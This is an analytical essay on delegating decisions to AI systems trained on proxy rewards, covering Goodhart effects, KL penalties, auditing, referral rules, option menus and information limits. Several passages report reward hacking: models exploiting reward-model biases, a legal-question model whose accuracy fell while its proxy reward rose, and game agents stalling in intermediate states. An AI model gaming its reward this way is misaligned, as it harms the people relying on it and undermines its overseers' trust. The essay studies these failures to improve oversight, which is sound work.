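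Their second result concerns the KL penalty and doesn't require independence. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original chatbot, another chatbot can have an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Suppose the original gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. If a new chatbot's reward exceeds 1,000 in 1 percent of its answers, the average rises by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If its reward instead exceeds a million in one answer out of 100,000, the average rises by at least about 10 again, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If true value is light-tailed, its average barely changes under such a small divergence, so almost all of the gain in reward is error.

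Kwa and colleagues concede that training may never find such a chatbot, since it is only one of many with a high penalized reward. They also tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 chatbot outputs looked roughly normally distributed. A search for text with extreme scores reached 2.24 at best, against an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both reward models tested are small by today's standards.

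If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, more optimization should keep raising the average value, just as it would if there were no error. This is because the factor exp(score/β) splits into one factor for value and another for error. Yet chatbots trained on reward models get worse with too much optimization, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that value and error aren't independent in practice.

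The paper gives an example of how much it matters if the error depends on value. Value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for all others. This error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of value. But a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling option with a lucky error, so the average value of the selected options can't keep growing as the bar rises. The paper gives the limit of that average as 0. It is actually 1, because middling options near the top of their range need slightly less luck to reach a given score, but the average still levels off.

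*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) goes further in dropping the independence assumption. In one of its cases, a lighter tail on the error makes the true goal fall to zero faster. A principal therefore can't rely on testing the tails alone and also needs to judge some of the highest-scoring outputs.

### Recent training runs

Gans describes the dependence by writing the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that labelers happened to reward. In several training runs from 2026, such features came to dominate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model with information from inside the chatbot as the chatbot trains. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),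 reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

The largest fall in accuracy comes from *Better Call Reward* (2026), which followed a language model as it trained on legal questions. On 320 questions held out from training, the model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

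| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | KL divergence | True accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.0009 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.0020 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.0073 | 33.3% |

With only 84 questions, the decline between any two neighboring rows could be chance, but the result on 320 questions clearly shows a decline. The KL divergence stayed below 0.01 even as a third of the correct answers were lost, so a small divergence did not guarantee safety here.

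Optimization can also increase successes and some kinds of failure at the same time. *CriticHack* (2026) studied a reward model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. The model separated successes from failures well overall but tended to accept attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object. Optimizing against it could raise both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures, so an owner who tracked only successes would have missed the increase in failures.

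The KL penalty may have a further weakness for very capable systems, because the original chatbot only predicts what people would write. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that staying close to a predictive model of a trusted policy, rather than to the policy itself, does not reliably control an advanced agent. They say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, although an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the theory is relevant.

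### Decisions that affect later ones

When each decision affects the next, a small change in behavior can lead to very different situations. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. When an agent gave slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stayed close to the base behavior, but the patient's glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in actions left the true reward no better than under the base behavior (about −73,000 in both cases). Penalizing changes in the state-action combinations the agent reached improved it to about −48,000.

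One kind of guarantee survives even though the agent helps choose its own future decisions. Suppose the proxy reward is never more than ε from the true reward, in any state the agent could reach. Let a reward k steps ahead count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1. Then the true and proxy totals of any policy differ by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

The policy that is best by the proxy has a true total at most ε/(1 − γ) below its proxy total. Its proxy total is at least that of the truly best policy, which is in turn at most ε/(1 − γ) below that policy's true total. Therefore

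true reward lost ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

If the proxy's error is at most $10 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent loses at most $2,000 in total. This extends to sequential decisions the static bounds that assumed a limit on the proxy's error. The bound holds under any amount of optimization because the error limit covers every state that optimization could reach.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an apparently slight error with severe results. In their three-state example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability p and reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. There it can stay, or move on to a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on. Marklund and colleagues calculate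 in the extended version that it earns an average of p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p) per step. With p = 0.01 and M = 100, that is 0.97.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 = 5, perhaps because people like to see the agent getting closer to the goal. The proxy then gives 5 per step for staying there, while moving on to the goal and starting again averages only about 1. So the agent stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

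This doesn't contradict the guarantee. The proxy is wrong by 6 in the intermediate state, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 12 per step, and the actual loss is 1.97. An error of 6 is small compared with the goal's reward of 100, but the agent can reach the goal so rarely that even perfect behavior earns less than 1 per step. The error is therefore large compared with the reward the agent can sustain, which violates the premise that it is small everywhere by that measure.

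Marklund and colleagues define the confusion of means with ends more generally as mixing into the reward some of each state's long-run value, which includes the rewards the state is likely to lead to. With the numbers above, the agent stays in the intermediate state once long-run value makes up just over 2 percent of the mixture. They also prove that reward learning can produce this mistake. If people compare single steps by how promising the resulting states are, but the learning method assumes they are comparing immediate rewards, the method learns the long-run value itself, up to a constant. The agent then settles in the intermediate state for almost any M above 1.

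The bonuses in potential shaping are harmless because the agent in effect loses the bonus for a state when it leaves. Here the agent receives the bonus again on every step that it stays.

The example depends on two features of the environment: the agent can't visit the best states often, and it can stay in promising but unrewarding ones indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues find both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that had learned its reward from people stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Similarly, in the game Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. They also discuss hypothetical cases, such as an AI therapist that keeps assigning easy exercises because a cured patient would leave. They acknowledge that their exact definition probably won't hold in real settings. An assistant that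 learned to value inspections because they lead to good repairs could fail in the same way by ordering inspection after inspection.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Optimization can also do harm when the proxy is accurate about everything it measures but leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several valuable features and limited resources to produce them. If the proxy omits some of the features, maximizing it drives each of those to its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. Similarly, if an assistant scores bids only by price and the length of the guarantee, contractors have reason to cut workmanship to the lowest level they can get away with.

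In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when optimizing a proxy is harmful overall. In one of his examples, the features x and y cannot be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The best choice is x = y = 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25. Neth calls the difference, about 2.4, the ideal proxy loss.

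Using the proxy can lower or raise utility, depending on the starting point. From x = y = 3, utility drops from 6 to 4.25, so the actual proxy loss is 1.75. From x = y = 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so a principal with no better alternative should use the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness, which roughly means that reducing any feature without limit also reduces utility without limit. Neth objects that this doesn't guarantee harm, because the lower limits on the features may stop the reduction early, as they do in the second case. The condition also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, though proxies can clearly do harm under such functions too.

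He replaces it with two conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every truly best state keeps at least one ignored feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy can't produce a best state. Actual Balance holds when some ignored feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves the principal worse off than if she had done nothing. The second condition is more useful to an owner because she can check it without knowing the best state. Actual Balance holds for her assistant if no saving on price could make up for the worst possible workmanship.

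The argument describes where optimization ends up but not how fast, so optimizing a proxy may do good for years before it gets there. The argument also requires the proxy to ignore a feature completely. If the proxy in the example gave y half its proper weight, maximizing it would lead to x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, and the loss would be only 0.17 instead of 2.4. Adding a crude measure of workmanship to the assistant's score could therefore help much more than refining its estimate of price.

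One remedy Neth considers is changing the proxy as conditions change. This can work in theory, but it requires measuring how much each feature matters in each state, and a principal who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He finds it more plausible to stop optimizing when true utility starts to fall, but that requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, which is difficult if the harm appears late or has other causes.

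The audit methods described earlier can supply some of that knowledge, provided the principal draws a fresh sample from the decisions the system now faces. In the legal training run, checks on just 84 questions showed that accuracy was falling by step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward was still rising.

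## Deciding whether to delegate, and which decisions

The assistant's expected loss of $200 per quote is a reason not to delegate repair decisions only if the owner would lose less by making them herself. She makes mistakes too, and reviewing a quote takes time. Suppose her hurried valuations are typically $1,000 off. If quotes are evenly spread, these errors cost her an average of $50 per quote, so she should delegate if the time she would spend reviewing a quote is worth more than $150.

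Deciding whether to delegate may not require a precise estimate of the loss. The company that audited its assistant put the loss at $14 to $32 per quote. If an employee's time would cost $40 per quote, the assistant is cheaper than even an employee who never makes a mistake, provided next year's quotes resemble last year's.

### Trusting a delegate with every decision

Unlike the company, someone who gives an assistant general authority over her affairs doesn't know what kinds of decisions she is handing over. Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should accept a delegate for any decision that might come up. They consider the delegate's beliefs, its values and its reach, which is the decision problems and options it can encounter or bring about. In their terms, a principal "values" a delegate if, for every decision problem, she expects its choice to be at least as good for her as any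 option she could pick in advance.

If the delegate shares her values and faces the same problems, only its beliefs matter. The condition she needs is then total trust, which comes from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*. For every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the delegate's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where the average uses the principal's own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues prove that she values the delegate exactly when she totally trusts it.

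An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose that when the assistant estimates a repair's value at $8,000 or more, the owner expects it to be worth only $7,000. If the choice is between the repair and a cash sum just below $8,000, the assistant takes the repair whenever its estimate is $8,000 or more, but the owner would do better to take the cash every time. Whenever total trust fails, there is a decision like this one that she should make herself.

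Total trust doesn't require the person delegating to adopt the delegate's opinions. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, she thinks two possibilities are equally likely. If the first is true, the delegate gives it a 90 percent chance, and if the second is true, the delegate gives that one an 80 percent chance. She can therefore infer from the 90 percent figure that the first is true, which makes her more confident than the delegate. She would still let the delegate decide anything that depends on which possibility is true.

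However, better average accuracy isn't enough to justify delegating. Suppose she gives an event a 40 percent chance. She expects the delegate to estimate 90 percent half the time, with the event happening in 80 percent of those cases, and 40 percent the other half, with the event never happening. Its expected squared error is 0.165, compared with 0.24 for her own forecast, so it would serve her better if thresholds were evenly spread. But at a threshold of 85 percent, it acts whenever its estimate is 90 percent, and she loses an average of 0.025 per decision compared with never acting. Dorst and colleagues use these numbers to show that an advantage in squared error doesn't imply trust. They prove that she totally trusts an estimate of a single quantity exactly when she expects it to beat her own under every strictly proper score of the kind they consider.

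### When values differ too

Herrmann and colleagues extend the analysis to a delegate with its own utility function. Their theorem assumes a finite number of possible states and two parties who both maximize expected utility. It also has four more specific premises:

- Clarity: the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- Richness: given any two acts and any event, there is a third act that matches the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't.
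- Stochastic choice: a delegate that is indifferent between two options might pick either.
- Constant acts: the principal strictly prefers one outcome to another, and for each of them there is an act that produces it in every state.

Under these premises, the principal values the delegate if and only if it strictly prefers one act to another whenever she would after learning its beliefs and values. It follows that a delegate she values can't think one event more probable than another if she, having learned this, would think the reverse.

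The condition is so demanding because richness lets us isolate any disagreement. If the delegate, given certain beliefs and values, prefers b where she would prefer a, we can build a decision in which the choice between a and b matters only when the delegate has those beliefs and values. Delegating that decision makes her worse off, because no other case offsets the loss.

In the repair example, even an assistant that valued the $6,000 repair at $6,001 would fail the test, because a contractor might quote $6,000.50. But if quotes were evenly spread, this error would cost the owner an average of about five thousandths of a cent per quote. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps explain why full automation might be inadvisable even for capable systems. This seems to read too much into the theorem, which shows that some decision would go badly but not that such decisions are common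 or expensive.

They also concede that real AI systems, whose choices can depend on context, rarely maximize expected utility. They argue that if broad delegation is this hard to justify with a transparent and rational delegate, it can only be harder to justify with an opaque one.

### Delegating a known class of decisions

A principal who knows what kind of decision will arise can accept a delegate she disagrees with. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, she will face a single bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and −x if it doesn't. She gives rain a 50 percent chance. The delegate will report either 60 or 40 percent, and she considers it badly underconfident, so she will be sure of rain if it reports 60 and sure of a dry day if it reports 40.

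Delegating is at least as good for her as deciding herself at every x. When x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the delegate makes the same choice whatever its forecast, and she would have made that choice too. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the delegate accepts only when it will rain. She still disagrees with the delegate about particular bets, since at x = 0.9 it refuses even on days when she would be sure of rain.

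But if she can see the forecast before deciding, she should use it as advice. With x evenly spread between 0 and 1, she earns an average of 0.125 by deciding alone, 0.17 by delegating, and 0.25 by deciding herself and treating a 60 percent forecast as certain rain and a 40 percent forecast as certain dry weather. The gain from 0.17 to 0.25 comes from removing a calibration loss, and a fixed correction to the delegate's forecasts would achieve the same gain without her having to read them.

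Herrmann and colleagues' example of Alice, Bob and the box is a closer decision. Alice earns an average of 2 by always opening it. Combining the box's contents, Bob's clue and his odd valuations gives 12 equally likely cases. In these he opens the box half the time when it holds −5, and three quarters of the time when it holds 3 or 8. Alice's average payoff with Bob is therefore

(−5 × 1/2 + 3 × 3/4 + 8 × 3/4)/3 = 23/12, or about 1.92.

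She should keep the decision, because her expected loss is 1.67 and Bob's is 1.75. The difference is only 1/12, so if opening the box herself took effort worth more than that to her, she should let Bob do it.

In the extended version of the paper, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could also learn whether to delegate by repeatedly trying both options. They tested a standard algorithm for this and found that it settled on the right choice when payoffs didn't vary much. In the box example payoffs vary a lot, and Alice would need about 27,000 trials of each method for the difference to reach two standard errors. Such a small difference hardly matters, so she could stop long before that. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error is a poor method when one mistake could cause a very large loss.

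### Delegates who face different problems

Comparing losses works in the box example because Alice and Bob face the same box. The payoff of any decision is what someone with perfect foresight would earn, minus the loss. If two deciders face the same problems, the perfect-foresight earnings are the same for both, so the one with the smaller loss has the larger payoff. If they face different problems, those earnings differ, and that difference can easily matter more than the difference in losses.

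Suppose the owner has time to collect only one quote for the $6,000 repair. With prices evenly spread up to $10,000, she gains $1,800 on average. The assistant collects two independent quotes and accepts the lower one if it is below $8,000. Her average gain is then

2 ∫ (0.6 − t)(1 − t) dt from 0 to 0.8 = 0.277,

in units of $10,000, or about $2,770. The assistant still overpays at times, which costs her $107 on average, but the second quote is worth much more than that. Reach can also work against her, if the assistant's search attracts a contractor who knows its valuation.

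For such cases Herrmann and colleagues propose a net score, the expected loss minus the expected gain, with lower scores being better. The gain counts the payoffs of winning gambles that the delegate accepts. Write A for the average payoff from accepted winners, B for the average amount lost on accepted losers, and C for the average payoff missed by refusing winners. The expected payoff is A − B and the loss is B + C, so

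net score = B + C − A = −(expected payoff) + C.

The principal wants the highest expected payoff, but the score also subtracts a penalty for missed gains. The payoff already excludes those gains, so the score counts them twice, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one delegate is always offered a sure gain of 1. Another is offered a sure gain of 3 half the time, and otherwise a gamble that wins 10 or loses 12 with equal chance, which it rightly refuses. The second delegate has the higher expected payoff, 1.5 compared with 1, but the score can rank it lower because it is penalized for the gambles that would have won.

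| Delegate | Expected payoff | Missed gains | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always meets a sure gain of 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Meets a sure gain of 3 or refuses the gamble | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The first delegate gets the better score, although the second earns the principal 50% more. A separate problem is that the tables in the extended version count avoided losses as gains. A delegate that received only offers that would lose 100, and refused them all, would then score −100 and look far better than either delegate in the table.

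The two ways of counting also affect the box example. The paper gives Bob's gains as 32/12, but they sum to 33/12 under its own definition and 43/12 in the extended version's table. His score should therefore be −1 or −1.83 instead of −0.92. Both are still above Alice's −2, so the advice doesn't change.

In a second box example, the paper recommends Bob even though Alice would do better without him. The box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut because the average is −$12.50. Bob again knows one value that it doesn't hold. He is averse to large losses, and the calculation applies his $50 fee only when he opens the box. Over the 12 cases, Alice loses an average of about $2 (25/12) with Bob, compared with zero without him. The net score, as the paper defines it, also favors Bob (20.8 against Alice's 87.5, where lower is better) because it penalizes Alice for every gain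 she misses by leaving the box shut. Bob would be worth hiring for any fee below about $45.80 per opening.

In a third example, Alice and Bob share beliefs and values. Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach the same three and two better ones. Bob's score is better by 1.46, and Herrmann and colleagues say Alice would pay him any fee below that. But her average payoff per box is 0.67 on her own and 1.90 if she delegates to Bob, so the most she should pay is 1.23.

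A principal should therefore compare total expected payoffs over the same period, after accounting for fees and the value of her own time. The score and the average payoff both describe a single decision, but a delegate with greater reach may handle many more decisions in a year. If Alice and Bob each open every box worth opening, the three boxes earn the principal 2 in total and the five boxes earn 9.5.

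### Referring some decisions back

A principal can delegate some decisions in a class and keep the rest, most simply by dividing them by type. The company's assistant lost an average of $400 per quote on major works and $15 on routine repairs. If an employee can decide correctly at a cost of $40 per quote, the company should send every major quote to the employee and leave the rest to the assistant. Major works make up 2 percent of quotes, so averaged over all quotes, the reviews add $0.80 per quote and remove $8 of expected loss.

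The score can further divide the cases into those the assistant decides and those it refers. If the true difference X between yes and no is always within ε of the proxy difference Y, an assistant that refers every case with |Y| ≤ ε makes no wrong choices on the rest.

With a repair valued at $8,000 and an error limit of $2,000, the assistant refers quotes between $6,000 and $10,000, which are 40 percent of all quotes. Referring them removes the whole $200 loss, so it is worthwhile if each referral costs less than $500 ($200 divided by 0.4).

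The guarantee doesn't rely on independent choices. A contractor who quotes $7,999 now has to persuade the owner, and moving the quote outside the range can't produce a wrong choice either. Contractors can still raise the number of referrals, and if every quote fell in the range, the owner would again have to review them all.

The rule is cautious, because it refers cases where a mistake is possible but unlikely or cheap. An owner who knows the typical error instead of its maximum can do better by referring a case only when the expected loss from following the score exceeds the cost of a referral. Suppose that, given the proxy difference Y, the true difference X is normally distributed around Y with standard deviation σ. The expected loss is the average of max(0, −X) if Y is positive, and the mirror image if Y is negative. Integrating gives

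σ [n(z) − z N(−z)], with z = |Y|/σ,

where n is the standard normal density and N(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. For σ = $1,000 and evenly spread quotes, the results are as follows.

| Refer quotes within this distance of the assistant's valuation | Share referred | Remaining loss per quote | Referral cost that makes this range best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $50 | $399 or more |
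| $500 | 10% | $21 | $198 |
| $1,000 | 20% | $7.50 | $83 |
| $2,000 | 40% | $0.60 | $8 |

At $83 per referral, the owner pays about $17 per quote for reviews and loses $7.50 to mistakes, for a total of about $24.50, compared with $50 if she never reviews. The first referrals reduce her losses the most because the errors cluster near ties.

Referring only scores within a range can miss large overvaluations. If an assistant occasionally overvalues a proposal by $10,000, the proposal usually scores far above that range. The owner needs a separate rule for these cases, such as reviewing every unusually high score and a random sample of the others. Referral also helps only if the reviewer knows better than the assistant, and ordinary judges looking for hidden damage wouldn't.

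### Limiting the delegate's options

An owner who has no time for referrals can still cap what the assistant may pay. With a cap of $7,000, the assistant can make a mistake on the $6,000 repair only by accepting a quote between $6,000 and $7,000, so its expected loss falls from $200 to $50 per quote. A contractor who knows the assistant's valuation can then overcharge her by at most $1,000 instead of $1,999. A cap of $5,000 would also leave an expected loss of $50 per quote, because the assistant would have to refuse worthwhile quotes between $5,000 and $6,000.

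When the assistant chooses among several kinds of option, its principal can remove the kinds it favors too much. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2022) study this problem in *Simple Delegated Choice*. Each option has a value to the principal that only the agent can see, and a fixed bias that both know. The principal sets a menu in advance, and the agent picks the option on it with the highest sum of value and bias.

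For example, suppose a standard boiler is worth $3,000 or $5,000 to the owner after subtracting its price, and a luxury one is worth $0 or $7,000, with all four combinations equally likely. If the assistant has a $4,000 bias toward the luxury boiler, it chooses wrongly only when the standard one is worth $3,000 and the luxury one $0. The owner gets $4,750 on average if she lets it choose between the two, compared with $4,000 if she allows only the standard boiler. If the bias is $6,000, the assistant always picks the luxury boiler, which is worth $3,500 on average, so the owner should allow only the standard one.

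The later version of *Simple Delegated Choice* (2024) proves that finding the best menu is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly when there are many options. A simple alternative is to allow every option whose bias is below some limit. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the values are independent, the best such limit gives the principal at least a third of what the best menu would.

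The guarantee weakens if the agent also has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal can't forbid. Instead of staying at 3, the factor then grows like log ρ / log log ρ, where ρ is the largest possible value divided by the expected value from the best menu. The guarantee also weakens when values are correlated, as those of competing bids often are.

Even the best menu may be worth much less to the principal than knowing what the agent knows. Suppose there are ten options, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being worth $1,000 and otherwise worth nothing, and the agent's bias rises by more than $1,000 from each option to the next. The agent always picks the option on the menu with the largest bias, so every menu is worth $100 on average. A principal who could see the values herself would get $651 on average.

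Bowers, Garbea and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment*, improve on the factor of 3. For any chosen percentage, their method finds a menu within that percentage of the best one, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It also allows for outside options and uncertain biases, but still requires the options to be independent.

The proof uses a fact that a principal could check directly. When the biases are known and there is no outside option, the 10 percent of outcomes that the agent likes least under the best menu supply at most 20 percent of the principal's expected value. If an audit of her current menu found that they supplied half, she would know that a better menu exists.

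Both papers assume that the principal knows the biases, or at least their distribution. With a reward model, she would have to estimate them by auditing the model and measuring how much it overvalues each kind of option on average.

### Limiting the delegate's information

More information usually helps a delegate decide well, but it also helps a hostile one do harm. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who doesn't know whether her AI is fully aligned or tries to do as much damage as possible. The AI decides whom to treat with a drug that gives a payoff of 1 to people it helps and −1 to people it harms. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit. She can fix the share of each group that the AI treats and limit how much its data reveal about individuals. She weighs the best possible result against the worst.

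Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit, and she puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI has unlimited information and must treat 4/9 of the group, it might treat only people who benefit or only people whom the drug harms. The payoffs are 4/9 and −4/9, and their weighted average is −1/9, so she would rather treat nobody. Now suppose the data can never show that a person's chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and the AI may treat only 1/6 of the group. The best-case payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treated people benefit, so the payoff is −1/18. The weighted average is 1/36, so she would use the AI.

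Limiting only the treatment rate would not have achieved this. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unlimited information, every unit of improvement in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. Limiting information improves this tradeoff because the limit treats information about benefit and harm differently. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI may see anything that identifies people who would benefit, but not everything that identifies people the treatment would harm. When the treatment is likely to help, the AI may see anything about who would be harmed, and the limit applies to information about who would benefit.

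Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is close to 50 percent. In their example with three groups, their formulas imply that she should use the AI in the group with a 4/9 chance only if her weight on the worst case is below 0.90. The limit falls to 0.71 for the group with a 7/10 chance and 0.56 for the group with a 1/10 chance.

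Delegating near ties is compatible with referring cases near the threshold for review, because the two rules apply at different stages. Before the assistant has looked at a case, a near tie means that the principal's own information hardly favors either choice, so she has little to lose by delegating it. If the case is still near the threshold after the assistant has scored it, the assistant's information hasn't settled it either, and a review is worth more.

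A principal with an ordinary reward model should apply these results loosely, because the model's errors are neither perfectly helpful nor perfectly hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. They also assume that the designer can construct data with exactly the limits she wants. An assistant that reads work orders and photographs gets evidence for and against a repair from the same pages, so removing only one kind would be difficult.
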